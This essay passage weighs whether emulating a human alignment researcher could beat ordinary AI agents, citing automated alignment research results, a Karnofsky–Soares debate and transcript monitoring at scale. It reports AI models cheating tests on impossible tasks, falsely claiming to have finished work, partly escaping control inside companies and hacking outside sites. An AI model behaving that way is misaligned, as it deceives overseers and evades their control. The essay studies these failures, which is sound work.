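Ordinary AI agents, which are not copies of anyone, can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. This stands in for humans supervising a superhuman system. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability.

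Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents, all instances of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. Each agent began with only a vague suggestion of where to look, and the work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the gain vanished when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

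Later results held up better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception and flattery. Anthropic reports that the best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Giving the agents human-written ideas to start from didn't improve their performance.

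Karnofsky and Soares discussed what evidence might change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if everyone was still alive and AI systems trained roughly as they are now had become the main contributors to respectable alignment papers, while still being silly in some ways. Karnofsky would reconsider his own view if AI systems were often the lead authors of interesting scientific papers but produced nothing comparable in alignment. Soares expected the evidence to be less clear, because he thought a lot of what people call alignment research was hopeless.

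The results from 2026 support Karnofsky on one point, since agents have found useful new methods without any obvious major change in their aims. They don't settle the disagreement, because the agents in both projects had a score to improve, whereas Soares was concerned with what happens when a researcher has no score or plan to follow. The evidence about restraint is less reassuring. Pistillo and colleagues describe 2026 as the year of the first real incidents in which agents inside AI companies partly escaped control, and say that misaligned agents have tried to hack government websites and other firms.

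On tasks with a clear score, agents that don't imitate anyone already beat human researchers, at a cost of $22 an hour. An emulation of Alice limited to familiar tasks would have trouble competing with them there. To justify its cost, it would have to be useful for work without a clear score, such as judging what an odd result means or whether a set of experiments supports a claim.

Bowkis and colleagues expect ordinary agents to have particular trouble with such work. Training on human approval rewards whatever looks right to the reviewer, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said in 29 percent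 of samples that it had finished.

An accurate emulation of Alice would make the sort of mistakes that Alice makes, which her colleagues have had ten years to learn. This advantage is still hypothetical, because the digital twins tested so far often answer more like the underlying generic model than like the person.

Reading transcripts of other agents' work might suit a limited emulation. If a transcript takes ten minutes, the 100,000 that Anthropic flags each week would take about 16,700 hours, or more than 400 people working full time for a week. A single emulation running 100 times faster than Alice could read them all in a week, but it would age nearly two years. The developer could instead give about 4,200 copies four hours of reading each. Each copy would be doing something Alice has often done, and its only power would be to refer a case to a human. The copies would share her blind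 spots, and some transcripts might contain text meant to mislead a reader, but almost nobody reads the transcripts at present.

Carlsmith suggests that developers first build AI systems that don't go rogue and that help with research for which they needn't be especially human-like. Those systems would then help with the questions that do call for human-like judgement, possibly by making whole brain emulation feasible. By then, much of an emulated Alice's ordinary experimental work would already be done, leaving her mainly philosophical questions, on which her past conduct is a weaker guide.
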